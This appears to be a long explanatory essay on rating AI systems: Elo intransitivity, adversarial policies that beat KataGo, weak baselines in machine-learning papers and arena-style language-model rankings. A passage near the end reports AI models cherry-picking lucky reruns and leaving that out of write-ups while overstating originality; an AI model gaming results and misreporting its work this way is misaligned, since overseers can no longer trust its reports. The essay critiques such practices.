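When the rating gaps between programs don't add up, entering the same program several times changes the ratings. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A scores 55% against B, B scores 52% against C, and A scores 90% against C. The first two results suggest that A is about 49 points stronger than C, but the third suggests 382. The fitted gap falls between these figures, and extra copies of B give more weight to the first two results.

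The table shows the maximum-likelihood ratings if every pair plays equally often and copies of B score 50% against each other.

| Copies of B | A's lead over B | B's lead over C | Predicted score of A against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 122 | 99 | 78% |
| 10 | 54 | 33 | 62% |
| 100 | 37 | 16 | 58% |

The true score of A against C is 90% throughout. Lanctot and colleagues give a similar prediction for ten copies, 63%.

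Copies of a player can also change the ranking order. In the previous example, entering eight copies of player 2 instead of one would put player 1 first. Near-copies have almost the same effect, and they are common in engine testing, where a pool may contain many versions of one program.

### How common are cycles?

In *JiangJun*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023) looked for cycles in more than 10,000 games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, that people played online. They grouped the players into rating bands, calculated each band's average result against every other, and counted the trios in which the first band beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first. These cycles were most common at middle ratings and rarer towards the top and bottom.

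Chance could produce much of this pattern. Bands of similar strength score close to 50% against each other, so a few lucky games can change which one appears stronger. If coin tosses decided every pairing, a quarter of all trios would form a cycle. When two bands had never met, Li and colleagues used Elo's prediction for the result, which makes cycles less likely.

They also found a cycle among three versions of a xiangqi program from a single training run, in which the first scored 62% against the second, the second 54% against the third, and the third 63% against the first. Each pair played at least 100 games. With only 100 games, a score of 54% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the second version's lead over the third may be due to chance.

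Bertrand and colleagues used far more data, with 4.7 million games between strong players on Lichess and 1.7 million tournament games of StarCraft II. They fitted a model that can represent either a ranking or a cycle and checked which described the main pattern. Chess was fully transitive when they kept only pairs of players who had played each other more than 80 times. The pattern was less clear with fewer games per pair, as we would expect if some apparent cycles are noise. StarCraft looked less transitive than chess even among pairs with more than 200 games.

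Smaller cycles could exist alongside the main pattern. Lanctot and colleagues cite earlier studies that found violations of transitivity among Go programs and in human chess games. Among strong chess players, however, the evidence suggests that cycles have only a small effect in ordinary play.

### Alternatives to a single rating

The safest remedy is to publish the full table of results for every pair of programs. But 20 programs form 190 pairs, so at 1,000 games per pair the table requires 190,000 games, and readers still have to decide which program is best.

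Bertrand and colleagues' model gives each player a second number, called consistency, which multiplies the gap in strength. A consistent player therefore more reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. The model ranks players 1 and 2 correctly in examples like the one above, but it requires estimating twice as many numbers, and they are hard to interpret if the results form a cycle.

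#### Nash averaging

David Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging in 2018. It treats the table of results as a game in which two people each secretly choose a program to play for them. It then finds a Nash equilibrium, a mix of programs that no other choice can beat on average. If several mixes qualify, it uses the most even one. Each program's rating is its average result against that mix.

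The mix for rock-paper-scissors is one third of each program. All three still tie, but the weights show that none of them is best alone. Adding copies of a program does not distort the result, because the copies share the original's weight.

In the example with scores of 55%, 52% and 90%, A beats everyone, so the mix is A alone. B and C are rated by their scores against A, which are 45% and 10%, and the match between B and C has no effect. If A withdraws, the mix becomes B alone, and C's rating rises from 10% to 48%. Lanctot and colleagues criticise the method for being this sensitive to who takes part and for ignoring so much of the data.

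#### Alpha-rank

Alpha-rank, which Rowland and colleagues analyse, also works for games with more than two players. For a two-player game, it can be pictured as two coaches who each have a program in play. From time to time, one coach switches to a program that does better against the other's current choice. The ranking reflects how often each program is in use in the long run. In rock-paper-scissors, the coaches keep switching and use all three options equally often. If one program beats all the others, both coaches end up using it and stop switching.

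In its strictest form, the method compares two results only by which is better, not by how much, so when they are close, a tiny error can change the ranking. Rowland and colleagues calculate how many games are enough to guarantee the right answer at a given confidence level. For ten programs whose closest results differ by one percentage point, their formula requires about 180,000 games per pairing for 95% confidence. Fewer games are often enough, but nobody knows in advance how close the results will be.

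#### Voting

Lanctot and colleagues treat each game or task as a voter that ranks the programs. They illustrate this with an imaginary pentathlon in which competitor C finishes ahead of A in most events and ahead of B in most events. Elo gives A and C the same rating, but C wins under a voting rule that follows head-to-head majorities.

The rule they favour, maximal lotteries, finds a mix of programs that no other mix would beat in a vote. A program that wins every head-to-head vote takes first place alone, but if the top programs beat each other in a cycle, several share first place. Removing the winners and repeating the procedure gives the next tier. Adding copies of a program cannot distort the result, and scores on different tasks don't need a common scale.

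Each vote records only which program is preferred, so the method discards the size of a win on tasks with graded scores. The tester also has to choose a voting rule, and the choice can decide the winner. In the pentathlon, two other standard rules produce a tie between A and C. None of these rankings predicts the score of a future match, as Elo ratings are designed to do.

### Exploitability

All these methods rely on collected results, so none can reveal a weakness that no opponent in the pool has attacked. Exploitability measures such weaknesses. It is how far a program scores below the fair result of the game when it faces the opponent best suited to beating it. A program that always plays rock scores 50% against an even mix of rock, paper and scissors players, but it loses every game to an opponent that always plays paper, which is half a point per game below the fair result. A program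 that plays each move at random with equal probability also scores 50% against the mix, but its exploitability is zero.

In small games, a computer can work out the best possible opponent against a given program. Go has around 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many for this calculation, so researchers train an attacker and measure how well it does against the program. The result is a lower limit on how badly the program can be beaten, because a better attacker might exist.

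A poor attacker makes this limit useless. Li and colleagues trained attackers against two xiangqi programs and reported win rates of 8.4% against their own program and 25.5% against a standard one. A copy of either program would score 50% against the original. Unless most games were draws, the attackers were weaker than a copy, and their low win rates are little evidence of what the best opponent could do.

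### Beating a superhuman Go program

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes programs trained to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. These attackers played thousands of games against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from their own moves. They could also use KataGo's neural network to predict its replies. They trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as they improved.

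The first attacker beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules in use. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing before it was safe to do so, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games of a new test.

A second attacker, trained against the repaired program, found a more serious weakness. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring and then captures the ring. KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until one move before the capture.

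Search helps KataGo resist the second attacker, but not enough to stop it. The table gives this attacker's results against KataGo without the repair. A visit is roughly one position examined during the search.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

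A score of 97.3% converts to a lead of 623 Elo points, so a rating list based on this match alone would place the attacker far above KataGo, a superhuman program. Yet amateurs easily beat the attacker, because it plays badly apart from its one trick. The results form a cycle in which KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. Cycles may be rare in ordinary games between strong players, but they can include even a superhuman program.

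People can use the trick too. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. But finding the trick took a lot of computation. Training the attacker took the equivalent of about six years on one graphics processor, or 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

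### Attempts at defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set a small share of its self-play training games to start from positions where the ring attack was already under way. The old attacker soon stopped winning, but after more training against the new networks, it won 47% of games against a version from May 2023 at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions and tried two of their own. For nine rounds, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. They also trained a new Go program with a transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design. The table shows how new ring attackers did against each defence.

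| Defended program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version won only 27% when KataGo had 65,536 visits. Against the program from the nine-round experiment, one new attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

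Another attacker exploited a different weakness from the ring. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. This worked less well when KataGo searched more.

Because the transformer program also lost to the ring attack, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training causes the weakness. A program that plays only itself may never encounter a ring attack and so never learn to judge one. They think training against a large enough collection of attacks might fix this, but in their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them.

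The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the win rates can't be applied to the versions people used in 2025 and 2026. To show that a newer version is safe, testers would have to train a new attacker against it. Beating the old attackers is weak evidence, because each of these defences largely stopped the original attacker and then lost to a new one.

### Comparing programs with perfect play

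In a game small enough to solve completely, testers can check a program against the solution. *Measuring the Solution Strength of Learning Agents in Adversarial Perfect Information Games* (Ahmad, Sturtevant and Bowling, 2021) does this for Chinese checkers on a 4×4 board with three pieces per player. This version has about 309,000 legal positions, and the first player wins with perfect play.

They trained a program in the style of AlphaZero and applied three tests. The easiest was whether the first player won when the program played itself, which always happened after 12 rounds of training. In the second test, the program moved first and played against every possible reply by the opponent. After 20 rounds it won 98% of these lines of play, and further training didn't improve on that. The third test covered all positions, including ones the program would never reach in its own games. The program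 was nearly perfect at choosing the best move in positions it could reach, but less reliable in the others.

An untrained version with the same search already won 88.6% of the lines, compared with 98% after training, so training removed more than four fifths of the failures. But even a program that wins nearly every line can lose every game if it always repeats its moves and its opponent knows one of the remaining losing lines.

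### Nim: rising ratings, little understanding

Nim is harder for such programs, although its perfect strategy fits in a few lines. Two players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player can find the right move by writing the heap sizes in binary and counting the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise, the winning move makes every count even.

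Heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 are 0001, 0011, 0101, 0111 and 1001 in binary. The columns contain 1, 2, 2 and 5 ones. The first and last counts are odd, and removing the heap of 9 makes them even.

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained AlphaZero-style programs on Nim with five, six and seven heaps, and rated each new version by playing it against all its predecessors. The five-heap program's rating rose quickly, the six-heap program's rose more slowly, and the seven-heap program's rose but levelled off after about 420 rounds of training.

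They then compared the neural networks with the known solution. The five-heap network correctly classified positions as won or lost 90% of the time, the six-heap network just over 60%, and the seven-heap network about 50%. The seven-heap network was also hardly better than chance at choosing moves. From the starting position, the program did not settle on any of the three winning moves, even after a search of more than four million steps.

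Even the 90% is less impressive than it looks. Only one in ten of the possible five-heap positions is lost for the player to move, so a program that always answered "won" would also be right 90% of the time. With seven heaps, that program would be right about 94% of the time, far more often than the trained network.

The ratings rose because later versions did beat earlier ones. To show what limited the programs, Zhou and Riis replaced the five-heap network with a table that had an entry for each position. The table, trained in the same way, chose the right move about twice as often as the network.

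Zhou and Riis's results show that a program's self-play rating can rise while it understands almost nothing about the game. They don't suggest that chess engines play at random, because Nim is an extreme case. If you cover one heap in Nim, you can infer almost nothing from the others about who is winning, whereas a partly covered chess or Go position still gives useful clues.

### What ratings still predict well

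Elo ratings are meant to predict results between players like those in the pool, and they often do this well. Bertrand and colleagues hid a fifth of the results in a range of games and had several models predict them. Their model, which gives each player two numbers, predicted better than Elo overall, and the improvement was larger in games known for cycles, such as simplified poker.

Elo also needs much less data than the alternatives. It can predict a match between two programs that have never met, which a table of results cannot do. In the example with scores of 55%, 52% and 90%, Elo predicted the right favourite in every pairing, even though its predicted scores were badly wrong.

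KataGo's rating was similarly useful to the people who relied on it. The program came out in 2019 and was widely used by amateurs and professionals, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before their own work in 2022. A high rating was good evidence for someone choosing a practice partner, but poor evidence for anyone who needed a program that could withstand a determined opponent.

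## Weak baselines in machine-learning research

Machine-learning researchers usually support a new method by comparing it with an existing one, the baseline. The new method corresponds to the program under test, and the baseline to its opponent. Tuning effort and computing budget correspond to the time control, because more of either usually improves the result.

Tuning means trying different values for hyperparameters, the settings that people choose before training. One of them is the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, and a bad value can make a good method perform poorly.

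In an engine tournament, each program has developers who want it to win, whereas in a research paper the same people usually run both programs and hope a particular one wins. DeepMind was in the researchers' position when it chose Stockfish's settings for AlphaZero's first match.

### How unequal tuning creates a gain

Suppose two methods of training an image classifier, a new one and a baseline, are equally good. With settings picked at random, each produces classifiers that label 70% of the test images correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point between runs. A researcher runs the new method 100 times with different settings and reports the best result, but runs the baseline only once.

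The best of 100 runs will score about 72.5%, so the paper reports a gain of 2.5 points. The new method comes out ahead unless the baseline's single run happens to beat all 100 others, and the chance of that is 1 in 101. Tuning the baseline a little helps less than one might hope:

| Runs for the baseline | Average apparent gain (points) | Chance that the new method looks better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 99% |
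| 10 | 1.0 | 91% |
| 30 | 0.5 | 77% |
| 100 | 0 | 50% |

Some of the 2.5 points are luck. If the settings account for a standard deviation of 0.8 points and chance for 0.6, the winning settings would average about 71.6% in new runs. The other 0.9 points come from picking the highest score, which also inflates the score of the best of 32 program versions.

The other 1.6 points are a real gain, because the winning settings are better than average, but they come from tuning. The baseline would have gained just as much from 100 runs of its own. Repeating the experiment doesn't reveal this. With 20 new runs on each side, the 1.6-point gain would have a 95% margin of error of only about 0.4 points, so it would be highly statistically significant but still no evidence that the new method is better.

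### Gains that did not add up

If many papers report gains of this kind, a field can seem to advance without improving. Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues found this in research on search engines in *Relative Significance is Insufficient* (2009). They went through ten years of papers from SIGIR, the field's main conference, and five years from CIKM, another conference. Of these papers, 108 gave scores on test collections from TREC, a series of public evaluations. Each collection has fixed documents, queries and human judgments of which documents are relevant, so scores from different years are comparable.

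Many papers on search reported significant improvements, yet scores on the standard search task were no higher in 2008 than in 1998. Only three papers reported a higher score than the best automatic system from the original evaluations. That system's score owed something to luck, because it was the best of many entries, but later researchers had the advantage of hindsight.

The same team reported in *Improvements that don't add up* (2009) that the baselines were often weaker than the median system from the original evaluations. A researcher could improve on such a baseline and still score below systems that were years old. Terrier, a free search engine released in 2005, beat all but four of the later published results on one collection. Few people noticed the problem, partly because researchers mostly reported only their own experiments and the 108 papers studied used 83 variants of the test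 collections.

The best original systems scored higher than almost everything that followed, so even if search engines had little room left to improve, that can't be the whole explanation. Nine years later, Lin (2018) complained that search researchers were still comparing their results with hand-picked ones.

Other fields had similar problems. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach examined 18 neural methods for recommending products or films. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, and simple methods often beat six of those. In *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (2019), Rendle, Zhang and Koren carefully tuned an old recommendation method on a standard set of film ratings, and it beat the published results of every newer method. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Musgrave, Belongie and Lim studied methods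 that teach a network which images are similar. Researchers had claimed that newer methods more than doubled the accuracy of older ones, but under equal conditions the improvements were marginal.

### Neural networks against equation solvers

Engineers use partial differential equations to describe how fluids move. Standard programs solve these equations approximately, and many researchers have trained neural networks to solve them faster. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) searched for every paper that compared the two on speed. They found 82, of which 76 claimed that the neural network was faster.

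They checked those 76 claims against two rules. One is to compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. Suppose a standard solver takes 100 seconds to get within 0.1% of the right answer, but only one second to get within 2%. A neural network that gets within 2% in two seconds is 50 times as fast as the solver running at 0.1%, but only half as fast as the solver running at 2%, which is the fair comparison.

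The other rule is to use an efficient standard method, because some are orders of magnitude faster than others. Of the 76 papers, 60 broke at least one of the rules, and two more may have. The 14 with strong baselines tended to report smaller gains.

McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. Five of them are in the table.

| Equation | Published speed of the neural network | Speed against the stronger baseline |
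|---|---|---|
| Fluid flow (Navier–Stokes) | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Fluid flow, another network | 80 times faster | slightly slower |
| Advection | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Burgers' | 22–75 times faster | 4–10 times slower |
| Poisson | 12 times faster | 35–500 times slower |

The stronger baseline won in seven of the ten cases, which shows how much a weak baseline can affect results. That proportion isn't an estimate for the whole field, because McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited papers on simple problems that they could rerun.

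Failures also seem to go unreported. Only four of the 82 papers said that the neural network had done worse than the standard solver. McGreivy and Hakim looked for further evidence in 60 papers on a type of network that experts know to be slow for these problems. Just 8% of those abstracts mentioned speed relative to standard solvers, against 80% of the abstracts in the group of 76. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a paper had to report a speed advantage somewhere in its text to be in the group of 76.

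### Optimizers under equal tuning

More recent audits have examined language-model training, in which a rule called an optimizer adjusts the model's internal numbers. Most developers have long used the optimizer AdamW, though many papers claim that alternatives train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers with equal care. They changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept any value that clearly lowered the model's prediction error, and repeated this until no further change helped. They did this for models with 130 million to about 500 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), then used the results to choose settings for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

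They measured an optimizer's speed by how much text it needed to reach a given error. If AdamW needs 13 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to reach the error that another optimizer reaches with 10 billion, the other optimizer's speedup is 1.3. Like time odds between chess engines, the speedup measures the handicap that would make the two sides equal.

No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. For the largest models, the best alternatives were only about 1.1 times as fast, and they did no better than AdamW on a set of ten language tests. Optimizers that multiply whole matrices, such as Muon, may lose this advantage, because each step takes up to 10% longer even in a good implementation.

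Tuning explains much of the difference from earlier claims. Several papers had taken their AdamW settings from a recipe published with GPT-3 in 2020. When Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate in that recipe, AdamW trained a small model up to twice as fast, a gain as large as several of the papers had claimed for a new optimizer.

Comparing optimizers with the same settings can be unfair, because the best settings can differ between them. The best weight decay, for example, was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion. The time of measurement also matters, because one optimizer may lead halfway through training and trail at the end.

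The corrected ranking still depends on the training conditions. In another 2025 benchmark, Semenov and colleagues found that two optimizers called Mars and AdEMAMix beat Muon, whereas Wen and colleagues found Muon clearly ahead of Mars. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates. Semenov's most thoroughly tuned experiments used small batches, which suit a few graphics cards, while Wen's used larger batches, which suit more hardware. Both rankings may be correct for the batch sizes tested.

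These tests don't show what happens at the scale of leading models. Wen and colleagues extrapolate that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but they didn't train a model of that size. The developers of Kimi K2, which is far larger, chose a variant of Muon.

### Thirty questions and a lot of luck

In early 2025, many groups tried to improve the mathematical reasoning of small language models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. They often tested the models on AIME 2024, a competition exam with only 30 questions, where one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points.

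A language model generates text partly at random, so its score changes from one run to the next. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran each model on the small exams with the same software and ten different seeds, the numbers that start the random number generator. The table gives results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the company DeepSeek and four models that other groups made from it by reinforcement learning. The figure after each ± is the standard deviation of single runs.

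| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

If two groups each ran DeepSeek's unchanged model once on AIME 2024, their scores would differ by 10 points or more about one time in seven. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. Of the methods they examined, they consider DeepScaleR the only one with robust gains across benchmarks.

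Hochlehnert and colleagues may be too strict about some of the other reported improvements. They point out that these lie within the range of DeepSeek's single runs, but averages of ten runs vary much less than single runs. STILL-3's lead of 6 points on AIME 2024 is about 2.6 standard errors, so sampling luck is unlikely to explain it. A better reason to doubt the improvement is that the lead falls to 1.7 points on the newer exam, which is well within the noise. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret such drops as a sign that developers had fitted their methods to the older questions.

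Ten runs with different seeds on the same 30 problems are like ten matches from the same 30 openings, and a model that happens to suit those problems will do well in every run. The seeds also vary only how the model answers. Training is random too, so one lucky training run can produce a better model than the method usually does.

Some gains were large and real, but their size depended on the baseline. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, a method called Oat-Zero raised the score of one of Alibaba's small Qwen models from 51.7% to 73.5%. The new score was 22 points above the original model's but about level with that of Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version, which scored 74.7%.

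### A bug on one side

A baseline can also be weak because of a programming error. Developers often train a reasoning model in two stages, first on worked solutions and then by reinforcement learning. Several groups proposed mixing the stages and reported that this worked better. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the reported advantage to faulty software that weakened the two-stage baseline.

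The main bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, such software splits each batch of examples into parts, adds up the corrections from all the parts, and then updates the model. With one memory-saving option switched on, DeepSpeed used only the first part's corrections. The new methods ran on software that doesn't use DeepSpeed, so this bug weakened only the baseline. A smaller bug gave words in short solutions too much weight.

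Fixing both bugs raised the average score after the first stage from 48.3% to 54.0%. The complete two-stage recipe averaged 57.0% on six mathematics benchmarks, while the best published score for a mixed method was 53.2%. Limozin and colleagues took most of the competing methods' scores from the original papers. When they reran two of those methods, the results were mostly lower than the published ones, so using published scores probably didn't favour the two-stage recipe.

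The best mixed method, SRFT, still beat the two-stage recipe on three benchmarks of science and general knowledge, scoring 62.5% against 59.9%. On another base model, Llama-3.1-8B, the two-stage recipe won by 22 points on mathematics, but earlier researchers had given that model a simpler prompt, so the scores may not be fully comparable.

SRFT's baseline was weak because its developers had trained it with a learning rate ten times lower than other groups used. With the usual settings, the first-stage baseline rose from 48.3% to 53.8%, and SRFT's lead over it shrank from 7.6 points to 2.1.

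In these experiments, reinforcement learning added almost 5 points after the first stage, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues found little benefit for most methods. The two results are compatible because the models had different training beforehand. DeepSeek had already trained its small model extensively on solutions from a much larger one.

The grading software can also fail. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, traced a 13-point gap between two AI agents to a grader that had left about half of one agent's attempts unscored.

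### Testing AI researchers against a human result

Claims that AI systems can do research also need a strong baseline. Improving on a poor starting program is easy, so the research group Epoch AI used a recent human invention as the reference. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one.

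The human invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI model had seen the paper. A score of 0% means no improvement on the existing technique, and 100% means as much improvement as SDPO.

At similar training times and without repeated runs, Sol reached 15%, apparently by copying older methods. A generous reading puts it at 35%, but its method slowed training down, and some of that score came from repeated runs. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

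Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments and kept the luckiest results, like the researcher with 100 tuning runs. Their working notes show they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also presented their methods as more original than they were. A reader without the human reference and the experiment logs could have taken both for successes.

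Newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper did better but still did not match its results. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, using a method that partly copied SDPO.

The test is demanding because it compares the models with SDPO, which was published only after it had worked. Many human attempts fail, and Epoch AI had no comparison group of human researchers with the same budget. The result therefore shows how far the models were from one successful invention, and they may have been much closer to matching a researcher's average month of work.

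In other tests from 2026, the models were also better at engineering than at new ideas. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents six days to work on the questions of two unpublished papers (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' own authors rejected both results.

The AI company Prime Intellect had agents compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, starting from a baseline of 3,290 steps. The human record was 2,600. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models, but none of the agents found a fundamentally new method.

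Even a record-holding baseline can leave room for easy improvement. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a 2026 forum post, describes a similar contest with an image classifier. Two older models, Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, began from the previous best human solution and improved on it. Most of their gains came from cutting an unnecessarily long training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9.0 and 9.75. The measurements were careful, with 200 runs per solution, but such a gain mainly reflects an untuned setting in the baseline.

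### Remedies and what they cost

#### Equal tuning

Giving both methods the same number of tuning runs is a good start, but a method with eight hyperparameters needs more runs than one with two. Researchers may therefore have to choose between equal tuning budgets and equally good tuning. An old method also benefits from years of experience with its settings, which isn't counted in the tuning budget. Publishing both methods' scores after 1, 10 and 100 runs would let readers see how much the ranking depends on tuning.

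Full tuning takes a lot of compute for large models. Wen and colleagues used less by tuning every setting on small models and only the most sensitive ones on medium models, then predicting good values for the largest. They checked one prediction for AdamW with a full search, and the predicted settings performed almost as well as the best they found.

#### Strong and simple baselines

To support a claim of progress, researchers would naturally compare their method with the strongest published one, but they may not know which one that is. McGreivy and Hakim recommend asking specialists and explaining in the paper why the baseline is a good one.

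Copying a baseline's score from an earlier paper saves money but also copies any mistakes. The weak baseline for Prefix-RFT, one of the mixed training methods, came from a score copied this way. Rerunning everything is safer, though even Limozin and colleagues could afford only one run of each of the two rival methods they tested.

A simple baseline takes far fewer resources and can be surprisingly hard to beat. In the Poisson example, the solver that beat the neural network by a factor of at least 35 used LU decomposition, a textbook method for solving systems of linear equations. If a simple method does as well as a complicated one, users will usually prefer the simple one.

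#### Several seeds, with intervals

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for small benchmarks. This is practical when each run only involves answering 30 questions, but much less so when each seed requires training a new model.

In the image-classifier example, the scores of single runs varied by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. With both methods' settings fixed, the researcher would need three training runs per method to get a 95% margin of about 1 point on the difference, and eleven for a margin of half a point. For a large language model, even a second run may cost too much. Researchers can then measure the variation on smaller models and state that the large model's result comes from one run.

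#### Baselines run by their own authors

A method's developers know best how to tune it, and they want it to do well. A contest can use this by letting each group enter its own method under the same computing limits, much as engine tournaments do. McGreivy and Hakim suggest that funding agencies pay for such contests, and they cite the protein-folding contest CASP as a model.

Contests take time to organise, and there may be nobody left to enter an old method. Entrants also tune their methods to the contest's tasks, so good results may not carry over to other tasks.

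### When a modest baseline is enough

A new method has had little tuning, while an established one may have had years of it. If every new method had to beat the baseline immediately, researchers would abandon some that only needed more work. McGreivy and Hakim accept this, and would reject a paper for an unfair comparison but not for failing to beat the baseline. Under that policy, researchers would have less reason to look for a weak baseline.

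A modest baseline can also be the right choice for studying one component. A researcher who adds the component to a plain system and changes nothing else can see its effect clearly and with few resources. Stockfish's developers isolate changes this way when they test a patch against the version it came from.

The effect may not carry over to a better system, however. Adding synonyms to users' queries might greatly improve a bare search engine but do little for one that already handles related words, so Armstrong and colleagues want researchers to try each new technique on several search engines. A claim that synonyms advance search needs a test on a good engine, because a test on a bare engine can show only that they help a bare engine.

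## Rating AI models against each other and against graded tasks

A paper on a new training method needs only one or two good baselines, but someone choosing among dozens of language models needs a ranking of all of them. People who make these rankings use the same two approaches as engine testers. They either have the models compete with each other or give them tasks of known difficulty in place of calibrated opponents.

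### How a public arena works

The best-known competition is Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the procedure. A visitor writes a prompt and sees two answers side by side, labelled Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site chooses the two models and reveals their names only after the vote, so their reputations can't influence it.

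Arena treats every vote as a game and uses a Bradley-Terry fit to turn the votes into ratings. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the system, came with a set of 100,000 votes, and the site has since collected millions. With so many votes the random error is small, but many of the gaps between ratings are small too. In the sample output of LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the site's public ranking code, four models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek are rated between 1074 and 1079. Each rating has a margin of error of 7 to 10 points, so the order of the four is uncertain. Their order also hardly matters, since a model with a 5-point lead wins 50.7% of the time.

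### Voters in place of rules

The rules of chess determine who won a game, but in an arena the voters decide, and their preferences differ. Imagine that 60% of voters always prefer model A's detailed answers and 40% always prefer model B's short ones. A's score of 60% converts to a rating lead of 70 points. Between engines, that lead would make A a slight favourite in every game, but here A is always the right choice for some voters and always the wrong one for the rest. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) objects to arena rankings because averaging all the votes assumes that users share the same preferences.

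Voters with different tastes can also produce a cycle. If a third of voters rank three models A-B-C, a third B-C-A and a third C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of the votes.

The prompts are whatever visitors choose to ask that month. When a prompt is easy enough for both models to answer correctly, the vote depends mostly on tone and layout, much as a balanced opening does little to show which of two strong engines is better. When a prompt is very hard, the voter may not know which answer is right.

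The ratings only compare models with each other, so they can't show whether answers are getting better. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* argues that voters have raised their standards. If people judge every answer more harshly, they will click "both are bad" more often, but the order of the models can stay the same.

### Adjusting for style and length

People tend to like long, neatly formatted answers. To separate this from the quality of the content, Arena adds style to the rating formula:

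P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B + S)/400))

S is how many rating points the difference in style is worth. The first version of the adjustment estimates S from the votes, using the length of each answer and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. If A beats B in 58% of votes, the plain formula puts A 56 points ahead. If A's answers are usually longer and the extra length is worth 30 points, A's adjusted lead is 26 points, and A should win about 54% of votes between answers of equal length and similar layout.

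Arena can estimate S because no model always writes the longer answer, so it can compare votes in which A wrote less than B with the other votes. But some answers are longer because they contain something useful, and the adjustment removes credit for that too.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extends the method to emotional tone because newer models on the site seemed more expressive than older ones. Voters may mark down a slow model, so the rival arena in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* also adjusts for loading time, which is a rough substitute for giving both sides the same time limit.

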